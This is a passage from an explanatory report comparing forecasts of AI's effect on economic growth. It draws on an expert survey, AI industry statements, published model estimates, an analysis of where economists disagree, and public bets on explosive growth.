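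Respondents forecast American economic growth, first without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance.

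The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth for 2045–49 and the doubling time it implies.

| Group | Growth, overall forecast | Doubling time | Growth after rapid AI progress | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 28 years | 3.5% | 20 years |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% | 23 years | 5.3% | 13 years |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 28 years | 4.0% | 18 years |
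| General public | 2.8% | 25 years | 4.5% | 16 years |

The economists' forecast for 2025–29 was also 2.5 percent, or 3.3 percent if AI progresses rapidly. By their forecasts, AI that outperforms people at most tasks would bring the next doubling of American output forward by only about eight years. If world growth rose by the same one point from 3.1 percent, world output would double in about 17 years instead of 23.

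Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, the time needed to build data centres, trade wars, ageing populations and falling immigration. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, reports in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that several doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

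Slow adoption cannot fully explain the 3.5 percent forecast. By 2045, at least 15 years would have passed since AI reached the capabilities in the rapid scenario. The economists also expected workers in that scenario to use generative AI for 62 percent of their working hours by 2050, up from 24 percent in 2030. They must therefore also have thought that AI's effect on growth would be fairly small or that other changes would offset it. One such change is a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, which they expected to drop from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They expected labour productivity to grow by 4 percent a year, faster than output.

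Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles. Some questioned whether American GDP would still mean much in such a world, since statisticians might not count production in space.

The uncertainty around these medians is large. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, the economists' typical range was 1 to 7 percent growth a year, with a one-in-ten chance of a result beyond either end. Output takes 70 years to double at 1 percent and about ten at 7 percent. AI company staff and policy researchers put the upper end higher, at 9.3 percent, which would double output in under eight years.

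This survey is better evidence of what economists think than the Metaculus forecasts are, because respondents worked through detailed scenarios and had to explain their answers. But only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed it. Just two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known, which included Nobel laureates. The survey also displayed past growth figures prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards them. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that were resolved much sooner, so their record does not show that they can predict growth in 2050.

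The survey also ended before most of the AI advances of 2026, though this may not have affected its economic forecasts much. In a separate panel in February 2026, experts thought rapid progress was more likely than the survey's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were similar.

### Forecasts from AI companies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested much higher growth. In 2025 he described a possible future in which "the economy grows at 10% a year" (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI*). In January 2026 he spoke of 5 to 10 percent growth alongside high unemployment (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared*). Moll and Imas cite a February 2026 interview in which he gave a figure of 10 to 15 percent, enough to double output in five to seven years.

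Others in the industry go further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could bring growth of 30 percent a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year, though the phrase could also mean several doublings over the decade.

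ForkLog reports that in December 2025 Elon Musk predicted double-digit US economic growth within 12 to 18 months, or by June 2027 at the latest. He also said that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years, according to the same report.

Most of these statements describe what could happen without giving a probability or naming the event that starts the lag, so they are hard to score. The speakers know about unreleased models, so they may see advances before economists do. But they benefit when investors expect AI to have enormous effects, and they can know what a model can do without knowing how quickly hospitals or builders will use it.

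The economist Tom Cunningham collected many of the published estimates in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). They come from sources including the Acemoglu paper discussed earlier, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Goldman Sachs, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Epoch AI's GATE model, and a paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh on full automation within 20 years. The last column of the table below shows how long world output would take to double if each effect applied worldwide.

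| Estimate | Effect on yearly growth | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | adds 0.07 points | 22.2 years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | adds 0.15 points | 21.7 years |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | adds 1.5 points | 15.4 years |
| BIS, 2024 | adds 2.5 points | 12.7 years |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | raises growth to 18% | 4.2 years |
| GATE, 2025 | raises growth to 30% | 2.6 years |

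The first four doubling times assume growth would otherwise be 3.1 percent. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity and Goldman Sachs's is for labour productivity, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Cunningham's summary table lists all the effects as additional growth, but the descriptions of the last two papers give total growth.

A model's result may also differ from its author's own prediction. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, said he did not expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. He thought growth that fast would take longer and was unsure how well the model fits reality.

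In a podcast on AI in 2040, researchers at Epoch AI discussed 10 percent growth a year by 2035. One of them expected economists to call that insanely high and AI researchers to call it insanely low.

### What the two sides disagree about

Cunningham argues that the two camps disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, and that they have similar views on adoption and on how easily AI can replace human work.

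Karger and colleagues tested this idea with their survey and reached the opposite conclusion. Two economists disagree about AI if both expect rapid AI progress to bring 4 percent growth, but one gives such progress a 10 percent chance and the other 40 percent. They disagree about economics if both give it a 10 percent chance, but one expects it to bring 3 percent growth and the other 8 percent. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and split the variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are, into four parts.

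| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% |

Disagreement about economic effects therefore contributed about 50 times as much as disagreement about AI progress. The result was similar for 2050.

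This is partly because the economists expected AI to have modest effects. Their median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.0 percent with slow progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one would raise expected growth by only 0.13 percentage points. With forecasts this close together, even large disagreements about how fast AI will progress would lead to only small disagreements about growth. The same shift in probability would matter much more to the forecast of someone who expected rapid progress to bring 30 percent growth.

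The scenarios may also hide some disagreement about AI. Two people would both choose the rapid scenario even if one expected AI to barely meet its requirements by 2030 and the other expected AI to far exceed them. If the second person also expects faster growth, the calculation counts the difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect was limited, since respondents' written explanations suggested that they understood the scenarios similarly.

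Cunningham and Karger's team also compared different groups. Cunningham compared economists with AI insiders, some of whom expect far more than the survey's rapid scenario. The 50-to-1 result applies only to differences among economists. Still, AI company staff and policy researchers expected growth of 5.3 percent in that scenario, compared with the economists' 3.5 percent, so the gap remained even when both groups considered the same description of AI. Both forecasts were far below Aschenbrenner's 30 percent.

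Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two sides remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. It suggests another possible explanation, that they start from different beliefs. For example, someone who starts from two centuries of fairly steady growth in rich countries will demand strong evidence before predicting 20 percent growth, while someone who starts from the much longer record, in which growth sped up enormously, may need less.

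The survey is good evidence that economists would not forecast a rapid doubling just because they became more optimistic about AI. It is weaker evidence about the gap between economists and company leaders, because few people with the leaders' views took part.

### Moll's bet

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person in some quarter is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. The bet uses the previous peak so that a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count. Only human beings count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

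| For fast growth | Stake | Against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

With odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the probability of fast growth, p, satisfies:

4 × p = 1 × (1 − p), so p = 20%

If they care only about the expected payout, MacAskill's side should think the chance that he wins is above 20 percent, and Moll's side should think it is below. In a boom, people who own shares in AI companies might already be rich, so winnings paid then would be worth less to them and they might want better odds. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the money to a charity working on AI safety or related risks. Nobody has put money aside, so payment depends on the bettors keeping their word.

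Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on an economics blog, calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll. A later report, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), gives different details. It says Moll would pay $80,000 or receive $20,000, and it lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's. The odds are the same, so Moll may have added a second bet after August.

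If MacAskill's side wins the bet, Moll and Imas will have been wrong to call double-digit growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Growth of 15 percent per person would exceed the average pace of the American boom of 1938–44. But one such year in the United States would directly raise world output by only about 4 percent, so world output would double soon afterwards only if the boom lasted and spread to other countries.

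Moll could win the bet under very different outcomes. Output per person could grow by 10 percent every year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2033, and so almost double, without meeting the 15 percent condition. Growth near Moll and Imas's own baseline of 4 to 5 percent would support their argument much better. If nobody developed AGI before 2033, the result would provide little evidence about the lag after AGI.

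Earlier bets cover the whole world and last longer. *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, describes a bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if, in some year before 2043, either world output or world energy use exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent. The energy condition could capture a physical boom that GDP failed to measure. The median Metaculus forecast for that much growth in output was 2055, so its forecasters gave the output condition less than an even chance of being met in time.

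Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes another bet, which runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether for good or bad. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. He thought he would probably lose an earlier AI bet with Barnett, but was willing to bet against Barnett again on growth.
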